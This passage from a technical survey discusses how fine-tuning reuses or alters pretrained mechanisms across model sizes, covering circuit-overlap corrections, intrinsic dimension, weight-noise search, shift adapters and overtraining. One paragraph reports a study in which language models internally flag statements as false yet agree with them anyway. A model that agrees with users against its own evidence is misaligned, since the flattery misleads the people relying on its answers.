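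The wrapper was thinnest at a learning rate of one-hundredth of the pretraining rate. At one-tenth, and when pretraining had included little of the new task, probing showed that the old ability had weakened. Claims that fine-tuning leaves mechanisms intact should therefore be reported with the learning rate, as should claims about drift.

### Why overlap scores mislead across sizes

Many studies find a circuit in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model, then report the share of edges the two circuits have in common. This score can't be compared directly between small and large models, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the circuit relative to the model.

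Makou and colleagues measured circuits in five Pythia models without any fine-tuning. The copying circuit took up 30.9% of the edges at 70 million parameters (29–32% depending on how common the copied words were) and 2.8% at 1.4 billion. In between, the share rose from 4.4% at 410 million to 9.1% at 1 billion. The number of edges depends on layers and heads, not parameters, and the 1-billion model has fewer of both, so it has only 10,009 edges.

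The method also accounts for some of the fall. The 410-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 80,581 edges, but the researchers set the pruning threshold 2.5 times higher for the larger one. That model's circuit was smaller and matched the full model less closely.

If a model has N edges and the tester picks two random sets of k edges, each edge in one set has a k/N chance of being in the other. The expected number of shared edges is therefore k²/N. (If the sets have different sizes, it is k₁k₂/N.) A score that corrects for chance is

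corrected overlap = (O − C) / (1 − C)

where O is the observed share of edges in common and C = k/N is the share expected by chance. It is 0 for random sets and 1 for identical ones.

| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the model | 1,324 | 80,581 |
| Edges shared by two random sets of 400 | 121 (30%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Corrected overlap if 200 of 400 edges match | 0.28 | 0.50 |

So a raw overlap of 50% is weak evidence of reuse in the small model and much stronger evidence in the large one. A fixed cutoff like the one Li and colleagues used also makes the models harder to compare. The whole copying circuit has about 409 edges at 70 million parameters and about 2,260 at 1.4 billion, so the top 400 edges would cover nearly all of it in the small model and less than a fifth in the large one.

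Correcting for chance isn't enough, because circuit extraction is noisy and the noise grows with the size of the graph. Makou and colleagues extracted each circuit three times, using fresh prompts of the same kind. They measured similarity as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges found in either circuit. This score fell from 0.795 at 70 million parameters to 0.385 at 1.4 billion. If the circuits are the same size, two extractions from the same model, without any fine-tuning, share about 89% of their edges at the smaller size but only about 56% at the larger.

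This gives a second correction. Let R be the overlap between two extractions from the same model, and replace the 1 in the formula:

corrected overlap = (O − C) / (R − C)

A score of 1 now means that fine-tuning changed the circuit no more than repeating the search would. Suppose that base and fine-tuned circuits of the full extracted size share 50% of their edges. The score is then 0.33 at 70 million parameters, where C is 0.309 and R is 0.89, and 0.89 at 1.4 billion, where C is 0.028 and R is 0.56. Both errors in the raw score make the larger model look as if it reuses less.

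The tester also has to state what counts as an edge. Pythia 160M and GPT-2 Small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but the published edge counts are 11,467 for Pythia and 32,491 for GPT-2, mostly because the first treats a head's query, key and value inputs as one connection and the second treats them as three.

Even a low corrected score doesn't prove that the mechanism is new. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare words had different edges but did the same job. Edges found only in one group's circuit improved accuracy on other groups 81–97% as much as on that group. They found this by running each circuit in the other condition, and the same check works for base and fine-tuned models.

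### Has anyone compared circuits at several sizes?

| Study | Models | Sizes compared |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Small transformers built for the study | None in the main experiments |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B, GPT-Neo 2.7B, OPT 6.7B | Three, each from a different family |
| Gupta and colleagues | Six families, 0.5B to 70B; circuits up to 14B | Several, but not to compare reuse |

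Wang and colleagues found that nodes and edges changed more in larger models, with OPT 6.7B changing most. This contradicts the common belief that larger models change less when fine-tuned, but each model size came from a different family, the result covers only addition and subtraction, and the rates of change were not corrected for noise.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) covered a wider range of models, twelve from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each, a small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was false, even when the model went on to agree with it. An update to Meta's Llama 3.1 that cut this false agreement tenfold left the heads in place. The study suggests that such heads exist at many model sizes, but it does not show whether larger models keep more of their circuits during fine-tuning.

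*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It looks for the edges behind a tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them", and ranks the top 300 before and after fine-tuning in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. After fine-tuning on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the task, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its "us" edges and 88% of its "them" edges, while GPT-2 Large kept only 10% of its "them" edges. Training to reduce the bias left 98% of the edges in place in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Large, it preserved the separate "us" and "them" circuits fairly well but disrupted the combined one.

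These results go against the idea that larger models reuse more, but they aren't strong evidence. Chance explains almost none of the overlap, since two random sets of 300 edges would share less than 1% in any of the models. Noise is the bigger concern, because the study didn't repeat the extraction on an unchanged model. Its circuits also seem to fit the larger model less well. The top 30 edges reproduced about 39% of the "us" score in GPT-2 Small and 14% in GPT-2 Large. Prama and colleagues warn against inferring general scaling laws from the differences.

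The models being compared must also have been trained equally, and released models rarely are. Gupta and colleagues found that a final stage of reinforcement learning made the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model follow hints more, but had no effect on the 70-billion one. The update to the larger model's weights was 45 times smaller, so this result isn't good evidence that the larger model resists change.

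A study that repeats the whole comparison at several sizes of one family, with corrections for chance and noise, still seems to be missing. The Pythia family makes it fairly easy to design. The 410-million and 1.4-billion models have the same number of layers and heads and differ in width, so their graphs are identical in size. The same is true of the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that those two, before any fine-tuning, processed one type of sentence structure in a similar way. The experiment could run as follows:

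1. Fine-tune both models in a pair on the same data for equal steps, at several learning rates and with three random seeds. Use one task that the base models do badly, such as arithmetic, and one they do fairly well, such as tracking objects in boxes.
2. Extract three circuits from each base model and three from each fine-tuned model, with fresh prompts each time. Adjust the circuit size until faithfulness is about the same in every model.
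3. Report the overlap corrected for both chance and noise.
4. Run each base circuit inside its fine-tuned model and report the share of the gain it recovers.
5. Copy the base weights of the circuit's heads into the fine-tuned model and see how much of the new skill survives. Include random heads as one control, and as another a copy that should change the behavior.

For one pair, one task and one learning rate, this takes 24 circuits. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to produce 75 circuits, or roughly 10 each. At that rate, 24 circuits would take about 240 GPU-hours, but the actual total would be higher because the 410-million and 1.4-billion models had the largest graphs in that study. If larger models reuse more of their existing mechanisms, the larger model in each pair should have a higher corrected overlap, recover a larger share of the gain with its old circuit, and keep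 more of the new skill when its old weights are restored.

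## Finding how small an adjustment is enough

Researchers can also test for mechanism reuse without locating a circuit. If a base model already has a skill, a very small or crude adjustment should bring it out. If larger models already have more skills, this should work more easily in them. The first prediction holds up well. On many tasks, one fixed vector per layer does as well as a method that trains about two hundred times as many numbers. The second is more doubtful. In the two well-known results that seem to show larger models need less adjustment, something else varies along with size, and a recent study of 18 models shows no clear trend with size.

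### Training inside a random subspace

In their 2020 study of intrinsic dimension, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models inside random subspaces to find the fewest adjustable values that reach 90% of full fine-tuning performance. Let θ₀ be the D weights of the pretrained model. Their method draws a random matrix M with d rows and D columns, freezes it, and trains only a list t of d numbers:

θ = θ₀ + tM

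Each number in t shifts all the weights in a fixed random pattern. Training starts with t at zero, which gives the base model. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that meets the 90% target. For the comparison below, the researchers trained each model 100 times on each task, with d ranging from 10 to 10,000.

For the largest model in the table, a plain matrix M with 1,000 rows would take 1.42 terabytes of memory, so they built M from a chain of structured random matrices that takes far less. In a second version of the method, they also trained one scaling factor per layer and counted those factors towards d. The table shows the intrinsic dimension for two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions, with about 363,000 examples.

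| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer scaling | QQP, plain | QQP, layer scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The larger version needed fewer dimensions in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was BERT on MRPC with the plain method. When the method could also scale layers, the larger version needed fewer dimensions there too, so individual figures are rough. The comparison across eight families mentioned earlier showed the same trend.

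Pretraining also affected the intrinsic dimension. The researchers pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured it every 10,000 updates. Its intrinsic dimension fell steadily on all six test tasks, although its size never changed. Among models of about 100 million parameters, RoBERTa's pretraining recipe gave lower values than the others. Differences in pretraining could therefore explain some of the trend with size across off-the-shelf models.

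The 90% target is also easier than it sounds. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC do mean the same thing, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%, only about halfway from guessing to the full score. (The target does rise with the full score, so a better large model has to clear a higher bar. This works against the size trend and makes it a little more convincing.)

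More importantly, a low intrinsic dimension doesn't mean that the weights move little, because a random subspace contains very little of the gradient, the direction that improves the model fastest. On average, it contains a share d/D of the gradient's squared length. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so with d = 207 the subspace contains about 1/1,300 of the gradient's length. To a first approximation, an update inside the subspace has to be 1,300 times as long as one along the gradient to produce the same improvement. The trend with model size therefore suggests that good solutions are easier to find in larger models, which is different from saying that they change less.

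### Adding random noise to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and removed the training. They added random noise to every weight and checked whether the model got better. Their measure is solution density, the share of noisy copies that beat the original model by a set margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m ]

Here s is the score on a task and ε is the noise, drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A density of 10% at a margin of 5 points means that one in ten noisy copies scores at least 5 points higher than the original.

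They made 1,000 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 instruct models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with σ = 0.005. Density rose with every increase in model size at several margins. In a separate count of 500 copies per model, the share that at least matched the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

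Gan and Isola also turned this into a substitute for training, called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on every new question. With the same amount of compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, it did not improve a GPT-2 model of about 100 million parameters and helped little at 0.5 billion. Its gains over the base model grew quickly from about 1.5 billion parameters, then shrank as the base model's own score caught up.

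Pretraining matters as well as size. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then tested noisy copies of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the copies continued the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. After pretraining only on lines, the original network was already correct, and adding noise didn't improve it. Density is therefore highest when a model has learned many things but doesn't yet do the task reliably.

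The trend across the Qwen models may be weaker evidence than it seems that larger models need less adjustment. If noise changes some of a model's answers but does no good or harm on average, at least half of the noisy copies will match or beat the original by luck alone. The 60–64% at 32 billion parameters is not far above that. The climb from near zero may therefore mostly show that noise stops damaging models as they get larger. That would make larger models more robust, but it wouldn't mean that better versions of them are close by.

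Density at a margin of 5 points also rose with model size, which is harder to explain by harmless noise, but luck still contributes. On a test with 200 questions, a copy that flips 40 answers at random, with no real improvement, gains 5 points or more about 8% of the time. The tester should therefore report the density expected by chance alongside the measured density, and rescore the winning copies on new questions.

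Gan and Isola also found that the copies that did best on one task tended to do worse on others, and that this specialization increased with model size. They measured specialization as 1 minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on seven tasks. Robustness may also explain part of this. If noise badly damages some copies of a small model, those copies will do poorly on every task and the rankings will agree. But if a large model is barely affected by noise, its copies' rankings will mostly reflect luck, which differs from task to task.

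The improvement from the noise was partly superficial. When Gan and Isola examined RandOpt's results on GSM8K for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found that 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. This still counts as bringing out a skill the model had, but in the first case the model had only failed to write the answer in the right place.

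### Is one noise size fair to every model?

Gan and Isola used the same noise, σ = 0.005, to measure density in every model. Its relative strength depends on how large the weights are. In the idealized case from the discussion of weight drift, where typical weights shrink as 1/√n with the width n, the noise would be about 15% of a typical weight in the 0.5-billion-parameter model (width 896) and 36% in the 32-billion one (width 5,120), so it should harm the larger model more. If typical weights were the same size in both models, the relative noise would be equal. In either case, width would not create the trend that Gan and Isola found.

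The choice of noise could still favor large models if small ones do better with less of it, and two results suggest they do. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added noise only to a model's last layer and picked the best strength for each model from four options between 0.002 and 0.032. The best strength tended to rise with model size. Gan and Isola found that none of the 500 noisy copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model matched the original on GSM8K at σ = 0.005, but RandOpt, using weaker noise between 0.001 and 0.003, raised the same model's score from 39.9% to 54.1%. A vote among copies can beat the original even if no single copy does, so this doesn't prove that the density was higher with weaker noise, but it suggests that the density of zero was a result of the noise setting.

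A fairer test would try several noise strengths on each model, for example doubling from 0.0005 to 0.016, and compare the highest density each model reaches. It could also be repeated with the noise in each matrix set to a fixed share of that matrix's typical weight. To separate robustness from density, the tester could choose noise that changes every model's outputs by the same amount, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. None of this requires training, but testing 1,000 copies of a model on 200 questions takes 200,000 answers per noise strength.

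### Getting the gains without changing the weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains and then showed that weight noise was unnecessary. They first found that adding noise to just one layer of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 instruct model recovered much of the improvement on Countdown. They then left the whole model frozen and changed only its output:

1. Draw one random number for every token in the vocabulary.
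2. Add these numbers to the model's token scores at every step, on every question, and always pick the token with the highest total.
3. Repeat with 1,000 different sets of random numbers, and score each set on 200 examples.
4. Keep the best 50 sets and let them vote on new questions.

Each set consistently makes the model slightly more likely to use some words and less likely to use others, and it can't add any computation. Yet on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this method raised the OLMo model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in all the weights reached 74.7% with the same budget. In a second comparison, Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's released code and 5,000 candidates for each method. They found no statistically significant difference between the two methods in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output noise was significantly better in three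 and worse in three, and none of its losses was on a mathematics task.

For strong models, even the random noise was mostly unnecessary. Sampling 50 answers from the unmodified OLMo model and taking a vote scored 92.1% on Countdown, against 91.7% for weight noise. Selecting the best candidates helped weaker models more. In the comparison that used the released code, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.9% on Countdown with plain voting, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with output noise.

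These results undercut Gan and Isola's explanation of why RandOpt works. They attributed its success to expert models that lie close to the pretrained weights, but Dufour and colleagues got most of the gains from varied answers, a filter and a vote. The selected copies were also barely experts. On Countdown, the noisy copies of the OLMo model that scored best on the 200 selection examples averaged 69.7% on new questions, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies and 67.7% for the original. The best single copy was 11 points better than the original on the selection examples and only 2.4 points better on new ones. (They ran these checks on one model and one task.)

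Dufour and colleagues did not test the density trend itself, because they did not count how many noisy copies improve at each model size. Their largest language model has 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola went up to 32 billion. Their argument that weight noise acts mainly by shifting token scores also applies only to weak noise. They compared the exact effect of weight noise with a linear estimate of how it shifts the scores. The estimate reproduced 89.7% of the cases where noise changed the model's top token at σ = 0.001, 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, which is too much noise for the argument to hold.

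The frozen-model results allow a rough comparison of model sizes. The table shows the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 instruct models before and after the vote with output noise. The percentage in parentheses is the share of the original model's errors that the method removed, which makes models with different starting scores easier to compare.

| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.3 → 56.6 (22%) | 60.4 → 82.0 (55%) | 81.0 → 88.7 (41%) |
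| MATH-500 | 29.0 → 40.7 (16%) | 48.3 → 60.0 (23%) | 62.7 → 71.7 (24%) |
| OlympiadBench | 9.5 → 16.7 (8%) | 21.5 → 28.7 (9%) | 31.6 → 40.5 (13%) |
| Countdown | not reported | 12.5 → 37.5 (29%) | 13.7 → 57.0 (50%) |

On three of the four tasks, the method removed a larger share of the errors as the model grew, while on GSM8K the share peaked at 1.5 billion parameters. This fits the idea that larger models have more ability that a crude adjustment can bring out. But the range of sizes is small, and voting works best when the model's most common answer is already right, which happens more often in better models. The trend may show only that larger models were closer to solving these problems.

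### One constant vector per layer

RandOpt and its frozen-model version both need 50 answers to every question. A simpler test asks whether one fixed change to one model is enough. The researchers behind the shuffling correction for similarity measures, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, began by splitting up what LoRA learns. Suppose LoRA adds ΔW to a weight matrix, and z(x) is the vector that reaches this matrix for input x. The contribution of LoRA is then

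ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

where μ is the average of z(x) over a set of held-out inputs. The first term, the shared component, is the same vector for every input, and the second varies with the input. If a base model already has a skill, LoRA might only need the shared component to switch it on.

The experiments used LoRAs trained on 18 models, from half a billion to 27 billion parameters. They covered 17 tasks that test knowledge, reasoning and text classification, and nine behaviors such as answering in French or like a pirate. On the tasks, the shared, constant component alone kept 85% of LoRA's improvement over the base model. With that component removed, LoRA still kept 61%. Either part can therefore produce most of the improvement on these tasks, so the shared component is often sufficient but not always necessary.

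They also found that LoRA moved the model's activations in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 on the tasks. This is not strong evidence for a constant push, because a LoRA with random, untrained weights scored 0.84 on the same measure. Activations for different prompts already have a lot in common, so almost any fixed matrix will push them in similar directions. The experiments that keep or remove the shared component are better evidence than the similarity scores.

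Gröger and colleagues next trained the constant part directly. Their shift adapter adds one learned vector to the output of each layer, the same for every input and at every position. In Qwen2.5-1.5B this takes about 43,000 trained numbers, against 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA. These are the average accuracies over the 17 tasks and 18 models:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.620 |
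| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.745 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |

The shift adapter and LoRA also learned to answer many of the same questions. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method also got 82% right, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two LoRAs trained with different random seeds agreed just as often.

The average slightly overstates how well the shift adapter matches LoRA. LoRA improved accuracy by less than 0.05 in 325 of the 918 runs, so in more than a third of the comparisons the shift adapter had little improvement to match. Full fine-tuning scored lower than both, so LoRA's score may not be the best that training could achieve on these tasks. All the tasks also have short answers that a program can check, which may make them easier to learn with a small adjustment than producing long pieces of writing or code.

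The nine behaviors were a harder test of whether the skill was already there. Some of them followed arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have taught. One replaced the first letter of the input according to a made-up cipher. Another answered with a word from a made-up table of 26 entries. This is how much of LoRA's improvement remained with only the shared component:

| Type of behavior | Improvement kept |
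|---|---|
| Simple operations, such as copying the input | 92% |
| Styles and personas | 88% |
| Arbitrary cipher | 84% |
| Arbitrary lookup table | 64% |

The constant part did worst where the model had to learn new information, as the reuse argument predicts. But 64% is still a lot for a table that was new to the base model. When Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter directly on the arbitrary rules, it did as well as LoRA. A set of vectors with tens of thousands of numbers can store a table of 26 words, and the base model only has to be able to use it. So a small adjustment that works doesn't always show that the base model already had the information. The researchers therefore say that an adjustment brings out an existing ability only if it also works on inputs that weren't in the training data.

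The shift adapter is more useful as a test because it can fail. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison at 15 stages in the training of OLMo-2-7B, whose size stayed the same throughout. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a shift adapter managed 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two did about equally well. Apparently LoRA had to build the ability early on, while later the model already had it and both methods could switch it on.

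A small adjustment can be enough and still be hard to find. Shrinking or enlarging a trained shift, or changing its direction, quickly reduced performance. To keep at least 90% of the improvement, its length had to stay between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained length. Steering methods, which estimate a helpful direction from differences between activations instead of training one, mostly failed to find such an adjustment. On the nine behaviors, the best of three such methods scored 0.17 for how well the model adopted the behavior, compared with 0.68 for the shift adapter. So if steering fails to bring out a skill, that is weak evidence that the base model lacks it.

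### Does a constant vector work better in larger models?

The shift adapter's accuracy stayed within 0.011 of LoRA's on every model, from 0.5 billion parameters up to the largest. Gröger and colleagues also report how much of each model's improvement on styles, personas and simple operations remains when only the shared component is kept. They measured this for LoRA and for an update that trains the same matrices without LoRA's limit on rank. Here are the results for the model families with more than one size.

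| Family | Kept by LoRA's shared component | Kept by the full-rank update's shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 96%; 1.5B: 98%; 3B: 96%; 7B: 95% | 0.5B: 79%; 1.5B: 79%; 3B: 54%; 7B: 69% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 92%; 3B: 92% | 1B: 73%; 3B: 88% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B: 95%; 9B: 95% | 4B: 91%; 9B: 94% |

For LoRA, the share hardly changes with model size in any family. For the full-rank update, it falls unevenly with size in Qwen2.5 and rises in the other two families. These results give little support to the idea that a simple adjustment works better in larger models.

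It is not strong evidence against the idea either, because a constant vector already keeps 96% of the improvement at 0.5 billion parameters, which leaves a larger model almost no room to do better. The test would need harder skills or a smaller adjustment to show a difference. The shift adapter also grows with the model, from about 21,500 trained numbers in the 0.5-billion Qwen2.5 model to about 100,000 in the 7-billion one, because the larger model has more and wider layers. A good next experiment would combine the adapter with the method from 2020 by training the shift inside a random subspace, reducing the number of dimensions until performance drops, and comparing that number between sizes of one model family.

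Among the tests of simple adjustments, the best evidence for a size trend is still the steering result from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which was stronger in larger base models. The difference may have shown up because reasoning over many steps is a harder skill than the ones Gröger and colleagues tested.

Gröger and colleagues also used their results to explain why random noise sometimes improves a model. Each behavior has a region of activation changes that produce it, and random noise improves the model when it lands in that region. They repeated the noise search with 300 copies per model at several noise strengths, kept the best 20 and tested those on new examples. On GSM8K, some of the kept copies still showed an improvement in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the 20 did. On the nine behaviors, the search found more successful copies where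 the regions were wider. It never found one in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, and found one 17% of the time in the quarter with the widest. Region width would explain the rise in density with model size only if the regions also widen as models grow.

Even a clear trend in the smallest sufficient adjustment would not show what ordinary training does. In Mistral 7B, a shift adapter recovered 97% of LoRA's improvement on styles and personas, so a constant vector was enough. But when Gröger and colleagues decomposed their LoRA for the same model, its shared component kept only 47% of the improvement on those behaviors and the simple operations. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the result differed between two ways of training. The shared component kept 93% of the improvement from LoRA but 2% of the improvement from the full-rank update. So a small adjustment can be enough to produce a new behavior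 even when training makes a different change. To find out how much a particular fine-tuning run reused, the tester has to decompose the update that the run produced.

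## Separating pretraining tokens from parameter count

Researchers who compare a small model with a large one are usually also comparing models pretrained on very different amounts of text for their size. Experiments that vary the two factors separately suggest that longer pretraining makes a model lose more of its abilities when its weights change, while extra parameters make it lose less. A trend across released models can therefore reflect size, pretraining length or the ratio between them.

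### How the two get tangled

Developers change many things at once between model generations, including the amount of pretraining data. Meta pretrained Llama-2-7B on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, about eight times as many for a model of almost the same size. This is one reason Li and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models can't isolate the effect of size.

Developers often train every model in a family on about the same number of tokens, so larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. EleutherAI trained each Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens. OLMo 2, a more recent open family, follows the same pattern.

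| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 300 billion | about 1,900 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 300 billion | about 210 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | about 43 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | about 4,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | about 560 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 trillion | about 260 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

A well-known 2022 estimate put the most efficient use of training compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers train on far more tokens than that because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run.

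Suppose that damage from fine-tuning grows with the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. The smallest Pythia models would then be damaged most, and a tester might conclude that the larger ones hold up better because they have richer features, when the real reason is that they had less pretraining for their size. A developer who increased tokens in proportion to parameters would see no improvement from scaling up.

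### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same fine-tuning methods to six public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion pretraining tokens. For instruction tuning, they tried seven learning rates per checkpoint and kept the rate that scored best on the new task.

The base model improved on every benchmark as pretraining continued, but the fine-tuned models did not. After training on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and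 colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, which is a rather dramatic name for a loss of 2 or 3%, although the last 700 billion tokens were expected to improve the model.

The longer the model was pretrained, the better it learned to answer questions about images during fine-tuning, but the more of its other abilities it lost. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the loss was large enough that longer pretraining made the final model worse.

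The researchers also tested two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2-7B at up to 3.9 trillion tokens and LLM360's Amber at up to 1.3 trillion. They describe the effect as consistent across models and tasks, but their headline figures come from OLMo-1B. At its last checkpoint, OLMo-1B had about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with about 560 for OLMo-2-7B and 190 for Amber, so the larger models were much less overtrained.

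Comparing public checkpoints also mixes the effect of pretraining tokens with that of the learning rate, because the checkpoints come from one training run and developers lower the learning rate as a run goes on. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

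They first added random noise to the pretrained weights and measured perplexity on ordinary web text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more the longer a model had trained. At first, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so the noisy version improved too. Past a certain point, the added sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and more training made the noisy version worse. With stronger noise, this happened earlier in training.

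Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. When the researchers instead chose the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining still eventually made the 30-million-parameter model worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks they highlight. In two cases, performance on the new task itself got worse.

The weights moved about the same distance regardless of pretraining length, because that distance depended mainly on the learning rate. Measuring only that distance would have shown little difference between checkpoints that lost very different amounts of ability.

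### Why might sensitivity grow?

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a simple network that multiplies two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and learns to copy a fixed linear map. Such a network learns the map's features one at a time, strongest first. If random noise with standard deviation γ then hits every weight, learning feature n changes the expected loss by

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

where d is the width of the network and σₙ is the strength of the feature. The σₙ² part is the benefit of having learned the feature. The other part is a cost, because noise in one matrix gets multiplied by whatever the other matrix has stored, so storing more gives the noise more to act on.

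With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The network learns weaker features later, so enough pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

For fine-tuning, the theory assumes that the new task uses the same features at different strengths. If the strengths differ enough, longer pretraining inevitably worsens performance on the original task after fine-tuning. A penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point delays this, but the model then learns the new task less well. The theory covers a two-matrix linear network, which is much simpler than a transformer, so it shows how the effect could arise but not whether it arises this way in real models.

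These results conflict with the idea that more pretraining always makes fine-tuning less disruptive. Earlier sections supported that idea by showing that, during pretraining, RoBERTa's intrinsic dimension fell and a constant vector became enough to bring out skills in OLMo-2-7B. But both findings concern the smallest adjustment that works, so a heavily pretrained model may need less change and still be harmed more by the change it gets.

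A standard approximation makes the distinction clear. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the rise in pretraining loss after a small weight update Δ as

rise in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the update. If pretraining doubles κ and fine-tuning moves the weights just as far, the damage doubles. The approximation holds only for small updates. Springer and colleagues found that larger ones did substantially more damage than it predicts.

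### Is the learning rate to blame?

Rofin and colleagues argue that overtraining comes from lowering the learning rate during pretraining, not from the token count alone. In plain gradient descent, the highest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so cutting the rate tenfold allows ten times as much curvature. Nobody has proved that this rule holds for language models, which are trained with other optimizers.

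The researchers estimated curvature in five models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B were the most informative because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Curvature stayed about the same while the rate was constant, even as the token count grew, then rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting and representation drift after fine-tuning also increased sharply at that point.

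This is good evidence that tokens alone don't explain the effect, but it is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues also pose a problem for the learning-rate explanation, because they all ended at a learning rate of zero and sensitivity still grew with tokens. But the two explanations overlap, since a 128-billion-token run spends 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as a 4-billion-token run.

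Watts and colleagues changed the learning rate directly, in models of 20 to 150 million parameters. Higher peak rates and shorter decay periods both reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model slightly worse. In one 60-million-parameter test, lowering the rate over the last 5% of pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities, while lowering it over the last 20% gave the best base model.

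They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training towards regions of low curvature by nudging the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then using the gradient from that point to update the original weights. They applied it to a 4-trillion-token OLMo-2-1B model for another 50 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total. After mathematics fine-tuning, this model forgot 31% less than one trained with the standard recipe for the same additional tokens. Two models with the same size and token count can therefore differ by almost a third in how much they forget during fine-tuning.

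The harm from overtraining also depends on how the model is moved from pretraining to fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reran the OLMo-1B experiment and compared an abrupt switch to instruction data with two alternatives. One gradually replaced the pretraining objective with the new one, and the other mixed in some pretraining text throughout. Both performed well on the new task and reduced the harm from overtraining.

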